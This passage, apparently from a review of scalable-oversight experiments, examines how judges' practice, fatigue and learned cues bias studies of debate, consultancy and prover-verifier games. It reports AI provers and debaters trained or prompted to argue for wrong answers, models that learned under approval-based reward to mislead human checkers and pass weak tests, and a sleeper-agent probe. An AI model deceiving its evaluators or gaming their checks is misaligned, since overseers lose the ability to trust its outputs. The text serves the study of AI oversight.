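All the paper's human evidence on sneaky solutions comes from ten people in a campaign that the paper describes as potentially flawed. The incorrect solutions in the main campaign came from models that had not been told to deceive. The caption and appendix mention the potential flaw, but the abstract omits it when reporting the fall in accuracy alongside the main campaign's results.

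### Which way the pilot's bias runs

In the pilot, the change in accuracy from the first round to the last combines a change in the solutions with a change in the judges. Suppose that accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from 85% to 75% (invented figures, like the adjustments in the table):

| What happened to the judges | Fall due to the solutions themselves |
|---|---|
| Practice raised their accuracy by 5 points | 15 points |
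| No change | 10 points |
| Fatigue lowered their accuracy by 5 points | 5 points |
| Fatigue lowered their accuracy by 10 points | None |

Learning would have hidden part of the real fall, which would strengthen the conclusion that sneaky solutions became harder to catch. Fatigue would have exaggerated the fall and could have caused all of it.

The effect of fatigue also depends on whether a tired judge defaults to True or False. Almost all the sneaky solutions were wrong, so a judge who clicks False by default catches more of them and seems to improve, while one who clicks True catches fewer. Comparing verdicts on correct solutions from the same weeks would help to identify such habits.

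Learning the material's regularities could have exaggerated the fall too. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks, while later ones had subtler flaws. Judges who spent the first weeks learning that wrong solutions ramble might have trusted the tidier ones that followed more than a newcomer would. (A small AI model could also tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by surface features early in training, but not later.)

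An experiment on the order of an AI system's mistakes suggests that early impressions have only a small effect. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people corrected boxes that a supposed AI system had drawn around faces in blurred photographs. In the first of two studies, everyone saw 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. Halfway through, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others, while for the rest it stayed at 60%. The order slightly changed how closely people followed the system within a session, but had little effect on the quality of their corrections. However, the task took only minutes, and a misplaced box is much easier to recognise than a flaw in an argument.

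The pilot's result has better support from GPT-4, a judge that doesn't get tired. Kirchner and colleagues had it rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution kept scoring very low, but the average score rose over the rounds, which fits a single flaw in otherwise sound work. The sneaky solutions probably did become subtler, but it is uncertain how much harder this made them for people to judge.

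The flat result for iterative goodharting is harder to interpret. The solutions might have become easier to judge while the judges tired, or harder to judge while the judges improved, or neither might have changed.

### Separating format from practice

When judges see the formats in a mixed order, a regression can estimate the effects of format and practice separately. Call the formats A and B, and set *format* to 0 for A and 1 for B. *Trial* is the number of verdicts the judge has given since joining the experiment, including the current one:

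log-odds of a correct verdict = β₀ + judge + item + β₁ × format + β₂ × ln(trial) + β₃ × format × ln(trial)

(The log-odds of a probability *P* is ln[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)]. It is 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%.)

- β₀ is the starting level: the log-odds that a typical judge is right about a typical item in format A on the first trial, where ln(1) = 0.
- The *judge* term allows for differences in ability. Without it, accuracy could appear to rise with practice just because weaker judges left early.
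- The *item* term allows some problems to be harder than others. It works best if every problem appears in both formats, to different judges.
- β₁ is the advantage of format B over format A for someone on their first trial.
- β₂ is the effect of practice in format A. The logarithm makes going from trial 1 to trial 10 worth as much as going from 10 to 100.
- β₃ is the extra effect of practice in format B. If it is zero, practice helps equally in both formats.

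Researchers should fit the model separately to correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, a judge who gradually accepts more answers of both kinds could seem to be learning or tiring, depending on the mix of answers. Researchers can estimate fatigue by adding a term for the time since the session began. This requires judges who return for more sessions, because time and trial number rise together within a single session.

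The model could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of round in OpenAI's pilot. Every judge was a beginner in the early rounds and had weeks of experience by the late rounds, so a large effect of round with no effect of practice could fit the data as well as the reverse.

Milička and colleagues used a related model in their study of AI-written text and plotted accuracy against trial number. At the rate of improvement they found with feedback, a reader who began at 55% accuracy would reach about 74% by the seventeenth and last trial. At that rate, the reader would be above 99% after 100 trials, which is one reason to use the logarithm of trial number in longer experiments.

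Their plot also shows that such a curve needs many judges. Each point averages about 127 verdicts, so its standard error is roughly 4 percentage points. Even so, the curve fluctuates so much that the researchers thought the steep rise after the first trial might be noise. With 20 judges, the standard error at each trial would be more than 10 points, and a study would need to group the trials into blocks.

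### When practice reverses the ranking

Suppose format A is a short explanation and format B is a debate transcript, which takes some getting used to. In this invented example, β₀ = 0.85, β₁ = −0.60, β₂ = 0.05 and β₃ = 0.15. The model gives these accuracies for a typical judge and item:

| Trial | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| 55 | 74.1% | 74.1% |
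| 200 | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| 400 | 75.9% | 81.0% |

The lines cross where β₁ + β₃ ln(trial) = 0, at trial e^(0.60 ÷ 0.15), or about 55. A researcher who collects 20 verdicts from each judge will report average accuracies of about 72% for A and 66% for B. One who collects 400 will report about 75% for A and 78% for B. Both results are accurate for the judges tested, but the first predicts how new users will perform and the second how trained annotators will.

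At 45 seconds per answer, 55 trials take 41 minutes. Formats could therefore swap ranks well within OpenAI's four-hour limit, and an average over the whole campaign would not show the swap.

The example assumes that practice in one format counts fully towards the other. If it doesn't, the researcher should count trials in each format separately. A judge who alternates between formats has seen only about 27 debates by trial 55 and may still be worse at judging them than at judging explanations.

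### Returning judges at Google DeepMind

A similar change seems to have happened in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a large fact-checking study. Prolific workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from realistic conversations, and judges could search the web. Some judges also got help from an AI fact-checker, ranging from search results alone to a full report with evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score.

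The researchers ran several waves of experiments with the same pool of workers. In the first wave, 475 people worked without help and were right 75.1% of the time. In the last, unassisted judges were right 82.7% of the time. The help changed in value between the second wave and the last. The table gives accuracy on the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident:

| Help given to the judge | Second wave | Last wave |
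|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% (better than none, p = 0.023) | No significant difference from none |
| Full report with verdict and confidence | No significant difference from none | 70.0% (worse than none, p = 0.004) |

The AI fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so judges who had become good at the task stood to lose more accuracy by following it. The last wave also had about 470 judges per condition, compared with 72, which made it easier to detect harm from the full report. But the larger sample can't explain why the quotations stopped helping, since it should have made a real benefit easier to detect too.

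Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unassisted accuracy to practice on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But they compared whole waves, so accuracy may have risen because better judges were more likely to return. Memory of particular sentences can explain little of the rise, because someone who judged 28 random sentences in the first wave and 28 in the last would see only 0.4 repeated sentences on average.

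Tracking the same judges across sessions keeps changes in who returns from being mistaken for learning. *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (2026) tracked six reviewers who scored chatbots' replies to people seeking counselling. Between two rounds, their agreement with an expert panel rose by 0.8 to 7.8 points, averaging 4.6. However, this average covers only the reviewers the researchers chose to retain.

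In the second wave, Jain and colleagues guarded against uneven experience by running ten conditions at once, assigning each a separate group of workers, and spreading people from the first wave evenly among the groups. They also measured unassisted accuracy again instead of reusing the earlier figure. Using separate groups left only about 80 active workers in each, so the researchers collected an average of 185 hours of judging per condition instead of the 256 they wanted.

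They also analysed only each person's first 28 tasks in some waves and first 42 in another, so that fast workers would not dominate the results. This limited how much practice a person could gain within a wave, but it didn't remove experience from earlier waves, so someone's first task in the last wave could be their hundredth overall.

One of the paper's main comparisons does not separate the effect of help from the effect of practice. The researchers tested a system that used the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and the majority verdict of human judges otherwise. The system was right on 89.3% of sentences with unassisted judges from the first wave, and on 91.3% with judges who saw quotations in a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the later judges' high accuracy. In the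 last wave, which had its own unassisted group, the system was right on 90.3% of sentences with unassisted judges and 90.5% with judges who saw quotations.

The study also offered some judges a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Without AI help, these judges were right on 68.9% of the 280 difficult sentences, compared with 67.3% for judges not offered the bonus, and the difference was not significant. The two groups worked at the same time and shared no members, so practice is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the bonus.

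### What the controls cost

Random order is the simplest control. It gives each format about the same share of verdicts from judges who are fresh, practised or tired. But the researcher needs all the material before judging starts, so people can't judge early rounds of training while later ones are still running. Judges also have to keep switching formats, which may slow them down or let habits from one format affect another.

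*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had 19 students judge AI maths answers, alternating between eight with explanations and eight without. No student saw the same answer both ways. Accuracy was 80.9% with explanations and 83.6% without. The students had little time to tire over sixteen items, but the study also can't show how experienced judges would perform.

Counterbalancing suits formats that need their own instructions. Half the judges complete a block of A and then a block of B, and the other half do the reverse. If a first block of either format adds 6 points to accuracy in the second, the benefit cancels out when the two groups are averaged. But if practice on A adds 6 points to accuracy on B, while practice on B adds only 2 points to accuracy on A, averaging raises B by 3 points and A by 1, which gives B a false advantage of 2 points. Comparing only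 the first blocks removes this bias but discards half the data.

If the order of formats isn't counterbalanced, judges may do better in the later format because they have practised on the earlier one. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each, and those invited back then judged an average of 8.8 debates, so practice may have favoured debate. Practice may have favoured consultancy at New York University, where consultancy started months after debate.

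Limiting session length reduces fatigue, and limiting each judge's total participation also reduces learning. With either limit, researchers must recruit and train more people to collect the same number of verdicts. Limiting total participation also prevents researchers from finding out how experienced judges perform.

Researchers can measure the drift directly with anchor items, which are either the same items repeated or new ones of equal difficulty, placed at intervals throughout the experiment. In OpenAI's pilot, mixing first-round solutions into the later weeks would have shown whether the judges themselves had changed. Anchors at the start and end of each session would help separate fatigue from learning, since a night's sleep should restore attention without erasing skill.

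Anchors take up a lot of judging time. If accuracy is around 80%, about 512 anchor verdicts are needed at the start and another 512 at the end for a 5-point change to be twice its standard error. With ten judges and one minute per item, that is more than an hour and a half each.

Repeating identical items also lets judges rely on memory. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge whether videos were real or fake, told them the truth after each verdict, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set of 40 videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another. Because the second phase had no new videos, the researchers could not tell whether people had learned to spot fakes or had remembered some of the answers. On the first set, people reversed 27.6% of their verdicts, which implies that about 16% of all verdicts went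 from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. New anchor items of similar difficulty avoid the memory problem, but the researcher has to establish that they are equally hard.

These controls can remove bias from a comparison without showing how a format's value changes as people get used to it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over repeated exposure. They show that randomising advice separately for each decision can bias estimates of what would happen if people received it every time, because earlier advice affects later decisions. An experiment that mixes formats at random can have the same problem.

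They propose a design in which some people always receive advice, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. Applied to a new format, it would measure three effects at any point in the experiment:

- The immediate effect compares judges using the format for the first time with judges who have never used it.
- The habituation effect compares judges who have used it from the start with judges using it for the first time.
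- The skilling effect compares judges who have just stopped using it with judges who never used it, while both groups work without it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the format's total effect for experienced judges. If a format confuses beginners but helps them later, the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive. A positive skilling effect would suggest that judges learned something about checking that they can use without the format.

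An experiment with five time points needs at least ten judges to fill every schedule, and many more to give precise estimates. When judges are scarce, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering a simpler trial in which each person either always or never receives the advice. That trial can estimate the total effect more precisely, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

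## Cues that work only for the outputs in the experiment

Judges can become more accurate with practice without getting better at checking answers. After a few hours with one AI system, they may notice that its wrong answers are longer than its right ones or often contain the same phrase. Using such a feature, called a tell, raises the accuracy that the researcher reports, but the increase disappears when the answers come from an AI system without the same tell.

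### Tells and general signs of error

A source is a particular AI system with particular instructions. A tell is a feature that is more common in one source's wrong answers than in its right ones, when the same isn't true of other sources.

A general sign of error works for outputs from any source, usually because it is the error itself or part of it. A solution that divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 contains a mistake, whoever wrote it. A quotation that contradicts the claim it is supposed to support counts against that claim, whichever debater chose it.

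Many features help judges spot errors from some models but not others. Vague wording, for example, may accompany errors in most current models but not in one trained to sound precise. A researcher can therefore show only that a feature works for the sources in the experiment.

### What a tell adds to measured accuracy

Suppose that a judge who goes by content accepts 65% of right answers and rejects 65% of wrong ones. A certain phrase appears in half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The judge starts rejecting every answer that contains the phrase and judges the rest by content as before. If the phrase is no more common in answers that are easy to judge, the results are:

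- Wrong answers rejected: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 82.5%
- Right answers accepted: 0.95 × 0.65 = 61.75%
- Balanced accuracy: about 72.1%

The judge has gained seven points and is no better at finding mistakes. The table shows what happens if the judge takes this habit to other sources:

| How often the phrase appears | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
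| 50% of wrong answers, 5% of right ones (the experiment) | 61.8% | 82.5% | 72.1% |
| Never | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 30% of both | 45.5% | 75.5% | 60.5% |
| 5% of wrong answers, 50% of right ones | 32.5% | 66.8% | 49.6% |

If the new AI system never uses the phrase, the judge gains nothing from having noticed it. If the system uses the phrase equally often in right and wrong answers, the judge does worse than someone who never noticed it.

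To see who benefits most from a tell, let *a* be the share of right answers that a judge accepts by content and *s* the share of wrong answers that they reject by content. The phrase appears in a share *w* of wrong answers and *r* of right ones. Rejecting every answer with the phrase changes balanced accuracy by:

½ × [*w*(1 − *s*) − *ra*]

The first term inside the brackets is the wrong answers the judge would otherwise have accepted, and the second is the right answers the judge now rejects. A judge with 65% accuracy gains from any phrase that is at least 1.9 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. A judge with 90% accuracy gains only if the phrase is more than nine times as common in wrong answers, and the phrase in the example would add only a quarter of a point for that judge.

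These cues help most where content is hardest to judge, so they can change the ranking of formats. Suppose judges who go by content alone are 65% accurate in format A and 70% in format B, but only format A's wrong answers contain a telltale phrase. Judges who have learned to spot the phrase will score 72% in A and 70% in B, so the researcher will recommend A. With another AI system that doesn't use the phrase, judges would score five points lower in A than in B.

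Judges who get feedback could discover such a phrase quickly. If half the answers are wrong, the phrase will turn up in about 11 of the first 40, and about 10 of those 11 will be wrong. Judges without feedback can compare the phrase only with their own verdicts. Judging by content, they would reject about 62% of the answers with the phrase and 45% of those without it, a much smaller difference than feedback would show.

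### Helpful and sneaky solutions that looked different

To measure how easily a reader could tell their helpful and sneaky provers apart, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small AI model to guess which prover had written a solution. They repeated this for versions of the provers saved every 400 training steps, and scored the guesses by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The score came close to 1 by the end of the first round of training, but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round.

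The small model predicted which of the two provers had written a solution. The provers had opposite goals, so anyone who recognised the author could usually guess whether the solution was correct. The researchers worried that their verifier would learn the provers' styles instead of learning to check mathematics.

The reward rule also affected how different the provers looked. Under the researchers' preferred rule, a prover got a flat penalty for any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average. They also tried a rule that counted convincingness only if the solution was correct (for the helpful prover) or incorrect (for the sneaky one). Under this rule, the small model could tell the two provers apart throughout training. The researchers suspected that each prover had quickly settled into its own style. They did not show human judges the solutions produced under this rule.

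Some early sneaky solutions would have been easy to reject without arithmetic. In one problem, Alex has 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, and the task is to find how many are left. The sneaky solution includes a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculation that Alex's relatives may have pressured him.

A judge who saw many solutions like this might learn to reject anything muddled. That rule would have failed on another model in the same paper, which was trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions became largely unintelligible late in training, although many were still correct.

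In the main human campaign, each judge saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so recognising the version did not help them tell whether a solution was correct. Judges could still have used differences in style within one version's solutions. For example, its wrong solutions might be longer than its right ones. The last-round result does not rule this out, because a very small model trained on little data may miss cues that people would notice.

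### GPT-4 as a bad liar

In the New York University experiment, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those in which it argued for the right one. With human consultants, however, judges did much better when the consultant was honest, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that a judge who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, could be fairly sure that it was arguing for the wrong answer. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge could never be certain of not having missed a lie.

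Some of this is good checking because a contradiction counts against any consultant. But the method works only if the model gives itself away when questioned. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 did so partly because its developer had trained it to be helpful and honest.

This weakness had disappeared a few months later, when Khan and colleagues used a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, as a consultant on the same kind of question. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an AI model picked the most persuasive. Judges were now less accurate when the consultant was dishonest. The judges and procedures also differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the change.

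Judges also seem to have differed much more in skill when GPT-4 was the consultant than in any other format. Based on Michael and colleagues' estimates of this variation, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 97% of consultancies with GPT-4, and a judge one standard deviation below average in about 52%. For debates between people, the figures are roughly 90% and 79%. The gap may be wider with GPT-4 because only some judges had learned how to expose it. But the estimates are very rough, because there were only about four of these consultancies per judge.

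The researchers also read the wrongly judged debates to see whether style had misled the judges. They found that the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in 13% of these debates and had fallen for rhetoric in 8%. In consultancies, both figures were 8%. Each percentage represents only two or three sessions.

An analysis of mistakes will also miss most cases in which style led a judge to the correct verdict. If a judge rejects a false argument because it sounds evasive, the verdict is correct and nobody examines it. Researchers would also have to read a sample of the correct verdicts to find out how often judges rely on such cues.

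### Debaters who gave up

Khan and colleagues had to deal with an even more obvious cue, because their AI debaters sometimes conceded despite instructions not to. The debaters conceded much more often when defending the wrong answer, so a judge who saw a concession could decide the debate without any skill.

If a model always conceded when it was wrong, judges would be right every time. But a deceptive model would not concede, so judges who used this cue would be relying on the model's honesty, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

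A minor rewording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions, which could raise accuracy by three points at most. But debaters conceded more readily on other sets of questions, such as general knowledge and mathematics, where it is hard to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. The researchers chose the story questions partly because a debater can usually find a quotation in a long story to support either side.

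Another cue was the word "critique". In some early experiments, a second AI model criticised each draft argument so that the debater could improve it. Debaters sometimes mentioned "the critique" in the finished argument, and the one defending the wrong answer was more likely to do so. The researchers told debaters not to mention it and discarded drafts that contained the word. They didn't use critiques in the main experiment.

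In one experiment, both debaters received the same instructions apart from the answer to defend. When the dishonest debater was given separate advice on deception, judging accuracy went up, usually because the debater then admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have thought the new instructions were an improvement.

Choosing prompts by judging accuracy would reward concessions, so the researchers instead chose them by how often a debater won when it argued both sides of each question. A debater that concedes loses more often, so this measure penalises concessions.

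The answer options may also contain cues. People who saw only the question and the two options were right 60% of the time, ten points above chance. Perhaps the correct options sounded more natural, or readers could guess how a science-fiction plot was likely to turn out. Such cues would help judges in every format and make every format look somewhat better than it is. The 60% figure comes from 480 verdicts on only 24 questions, so a few easy questions could have raised it considerably.

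### Cues that the procedure creates

An experiment can also give away answers through timing, names or the way it allocates questions. The researchers anticipated several of these problems:

| Cue | How it could reveal the answer | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Dishonest debaters often take longer to write | Michael and colleagues showed the judge both speeches only after both debaters had finished |
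| Identity | A judge may know how a colleague argues when lying | Michael and colleagues hid names until everyone had completed the feedback form |
| Fixed split | A judge who knows that half the consultants are honest can keep count | Khan and colleagues chose each consultant's side at random |
| Length | One side may write more than the other | Khan and colleagues held debaters' arguments to between 70 and 150 words |
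| Order | The correct answer may come first too often | Khan and colleagues randomised the order of the two options |

The precaution against judges using response time as a cue does not work for consultancy. The judge is waiting for only one speaker, so a long pause could still arouse suspicion. The cue was probably weak at New York University, because participants could log in whenever they liked and a delay might just mean that the consultant was in class. A researcher could remove the cue by releasing every reply after the same interval.

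A fixed split between honest and dishonest consultants is easy to overlook as a cue because it seems like good experimental practice. Suppose a judge knows exactly 6 of 12 consultants will be honest and has believed 5 of the first 7. The judge should then expect only one of the last 5 to be honest, before reading anything they have written. This counting will improve the later verdicts if the early ones were good and worsen them if they were bad.

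Choosing each side at random prevents this but leaves judges with uneven mixes of honest and dishonest consultants. Each judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had about 24 consultancies, so the number of honest consultants would typically vary by two or three from judge to judge. The researchers corrected for this by using balanced accuracy, the average of judges' accuracy with honest consultants and their accuracy with dishonest ones.

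Kirchner and colleagues gave each judge a balanced set, but the judges each made more than 200 verdicts and got no feedback, so they would have learned little from keeping count.

### Whether practised judges learn tells

No published verification experiment seems to have tested directly whether judges learn cues that work only for the outputs in the experiment, so the existing evidence is indirect. A direct test would train judges on outputs from one source, measure their accuracy on outputs from another without further feedback, and compare it with the accuracy of judges who had not practised.

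Studies of other detection tasks show that feedback can change which cues people use. Feedback made Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' study rely less on a misleading cue, and viewers in Hashmi and colleagues' study judged videos more accurately after receiving feedback. But neither study tested people on material from a new source.

Part of the debate study by Khan and colleagues comes closest to testing judges on a new source. Before the main experiment, the judges spent five weeks on seven smaller ones and gave 2,362 verdicts, or about 112 each. Between experiments, the researchers changed the debaters' instructions, the length of their arguments and the version of GPT-4. Judges' accuracy on finished debate transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% in all eight experiments. It would probably have dropped more if the judges had relied heavily on cues specific to one version. But the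 versions were closely related, and the judges could adapt as they went.

After the main experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-4 with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and collected 519 more verdicts. Accuracy on debates was lower than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. The judges' habits may have suited GPT-4 and failed on the new models. It is at least as likely that the weaker models argued badly for the right answers, since the most common cause of mistakes with GPT-4 was that the honest debater chose quotations poorly. Giving the same debates to new judges would have helped to separate these explanations, because new judges would also have struggled if the debates were simply worse.

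These judges had received no feedback since their initial training, which makes giveaways harder to learn. The New York judges got feedback after every session, so they had more opportunity to learn them, at least with GPT-4. Human consultants could stop using a giveaway once judges had found it, and the feedback meetings covered how a dishonest consultant should react to a request for evidence for the other answer.

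### When a model stops making familiar mistakes

In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed how judges' usual methods can fail after a model's training changes. They used two small open models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming, and compared each model's outputs before and after training on a reward that resembled human approval.

The 35 people who judged answers about the passages could read the text, but had only three minutes for about 5,000 tokens. They also saw which of two options the model chose and its argument for that choice. The ten students whom the researchers paid according to confidence judged the programs. No judge knew whether an output came from before or after the training, and no judge saw the same question twice.

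The researchers used three rewards. For the passages, two rewards came from models, one trained on verdicts that people gave in the debate study by Khan and colleagues and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers first watched people check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, mostly with simple inputs. They therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests, an average of 34.

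After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but judges approved of their answers more often. The table shows how often judges accepted wrong answers and how often they gave the wrong verdict overall:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Wrong verdicts overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier judges' verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
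| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance. The figures for accepted wrong answers use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

Carelessness does not explain the result. Judges used the full three minutes on passages from both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the programs from after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, and more varied ones. Error rates rose for 71% or 76% of the judges of passages, depending on the reward, and for 90% of the programmers, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people.

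The judges' explanations show that, before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. Some of its invented evidence was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing.

The programmers had often begun by looking for code likely to fail in unusual cases, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated control flow and fewer separate functions, so judges depended even more on their tests.

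Most of the signs that judges had been using were faults no matter which model wrote the answer, such as an argument that contradicts itself or a program that reads past the end of a list. The judges' mistake was to trust an answer because it had no such fault, which is reliable only if the model's wrong answers usually have one.

Suppose that 60% of a model's wrong answers and none of its right ones contain an obvious contradiction, and that half of all its answers are wrong. A judge who rejects answers with a contradiction and accepts the rest has a balanced accuracy of 80%, and 29% of the accepted answers are wrong. If further training of the model lowers the 60% to 20%, and half of all answers are still wrong, the judge's balanced accuracy falls to 60% and 44% of the accepted answers are wrong. Every answer with a contradiction is still wrong, but the absence of one is now much weaker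 evidence that an answer is right.

The kind of reward seems to have mattered. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models' remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the models had learned to exploit how people check answers.

The judges may have brought these habits from school, work or earlier programming courses rather than picking them up during the study. Either way, the experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on one version of a model can be a poor guide to their accuracy on the next.

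The researchers also found this problem in a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes an answer. In earlier research, this method was tested on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appears. It separated the flawed programs from the others almost perfectly (99.3% on the ROC measure). On the programs from the model trained on human-like approval, a similar probe did little better than guessing. People cannot see a model's internal activity, so this result is not direct evidence about human judges, but it is a reason to avoid testing any checker only on errors that researchers planted.

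### Testing practised judges on a new source

A transfer test compares practised judges with fresh ones on two sources. The researcher recruits one group of people and randomly assigns half of them to practise on the first source. Everyone then judges new answers from both sources, in a mixed order and without feedback. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| | Familiar source | New source |
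|---|---|---|
| Practised judges | 76% | 68% |
| Fresh judges | 65% | 63% |
| Gain from practice | 11 points | 5 points |

In this example, five of the eleven points carry over to the new source, and the other six depend on the familiar one. Without the fresh judges, the researcher would see only that practised judges fell from 76% to 68%, and could not tell how much of that fall happened because the new source was harder.

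Random assignment matters too, because otherwise the practised group might simply be the better judges who had stayed.

The test needs many verdicts because it compares two differences. For the six-point gap in the table to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs about 960 verdicts in each of the four cells. With 20 judges in each group, that is 48 verdicts per judge on each source. The actual number needed is higher because verdicts from the same judge tend to be similar.

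The choice of new source determines what the test can show. Keeping the model but changing the instructions that produce wrong answers would show whether judges had learned to recognise features specific to the original instructions. Changing the model would show whether they had learned the original model's general style. Replacing a model's deliberate errors with ordinary mistakes would show whether practice against deliberate deception helps in everyday use. The outputs Wen and colleagues collected would suit a particularly demanding test, in which judges practise on answers from before the training and then assess answers from after it.

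A researcher can run the same comparison with a new format instead of a new source. For example, judges who have practised on debates could assess step-by-step solutions to the same questions. Some skills should carry over, such as checking whether a quotation supports a claim, but noticing which points an opponent has left unanswered has no use outside debate. A smaller gain in the new format is therefore not necessarily evidence of tells, which makes this test harder to interpret than the one on a new source.

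In a live debate, the practised judge's questions shape the debate, so fresh judges who later read the transcript also benefit from them. If both groups do equally well, practice may still have helped the practised judges ask better questions. Using transcripts of debates held without a judge avoids this problem.

### Finding the tells in the material

Before judging starts, a researcher can look for cues by training a simple classifier to predict whether an answer is correct from surface features alone, such as its length, common phrases and punctuation. The researcher should leave the question out of the classifier's input and test the classifier on answers to questions that were not in the training data. If it does much better than chance, the material contains cues that judges could use without checking anything.

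Testing the classifier on a second source helps separate tells from general signs. A feature is a tell if it predicts errors only in the first source. If it predicts errors in both, it may be a general sign or a habit that the two models share.

A tell may exist without judges using it. To check whether they do, the researcher can compare how often judges reject wrong answers with and without the tell, then do the same for right answers. If practised judges reject far more answers of both kinds when the tell is present, and new judges don't, the practised judges have probably learned to use it. Comparing only wrong answers is not enough, because those with the tell might also contain mistakes that are easier to spot.

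Changing the feature gives better evidence. The researcher can add a suspicious phrase to some answers and remove it from others, without changing the reasoning, and see whether verdicts change. Khan and colleagues did something similar with an AI judge. Their debate software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and they altered these marks to test whether the judge used them. At first the judge's accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote its instructions, accuracy fell when they marked the honest debater's quotations as unverified and rose when they marked the dishonest debater's that way. The same method would work with human judges.

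Researchers can edit answers to remove a tell as well as to test for it. If the phrase in the earlier example appeared in half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, they could delete it from every answer or have a model rewrite all the answers in one style. Rewriting is riskier because the model might correct a mistake or introduce one, so someone would have to check the answers again.

### What judges say about their reasons

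Judges' own explanations can suggest which cues to test. Khan and colleagues required judges to write a reason before each verdict, and in a survey of 16 of their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. This is encouraging because a genuine quotation is evidence no matter who selects it. But people don't always know what influenced them. A judge might grow suspicious because of an odd phrase, then look for a weak quotation and mention only that.

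A judge's reasons can also mix evidence with guesswork. One debate published by Michael and colleagues asked why a Russian spy sold weapons to a group of Cubans. The judge chose the correct answer with 99% confidence, partly because one debater had not contested the other's evidence. Another reason was the judge's guess, introduced with the words "I feel like the end twist", that the spy was using the Cubans as scapegoats. Checking whether evidence was contested would help in debates on many subjects, but knowing how spy stories tend to end would be useless for judging a medical claim or a computer program.

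Hindsight can also distort judges' explanations. The New York judges filled in their main feedback form after seeing the correct answer, so those who had guessed correctly could easily remember having had a good reason even if they had not. Asking for an explanation before the verdict avoids this problem, but may make judges check more carefully than they otherwise would. To study how people judge in ordinary use, a researcher could ask for reasons on only a random sample of answers, and tell judges which ones only after they have given their verdict but before they learn the correct answer.

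## Crowdworkers and trained repeat judges compared

In 2022, researchers at New York University twice reported that debate did not help people answer hard questions. A year later, a group at the same university reported that it did. The first study used crowdworkers, while the judges in the successful one were university employees who came back for months. These results are not enough to conclude that debate works with trained repeat judges and fails with crowdworkers, because the studies also differed in many other ways, and one of the failures involved carefully selected repeat judges.

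### Crowdworkers with 90 seconds per question

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The two sides wrote independently and did not reply to each other.

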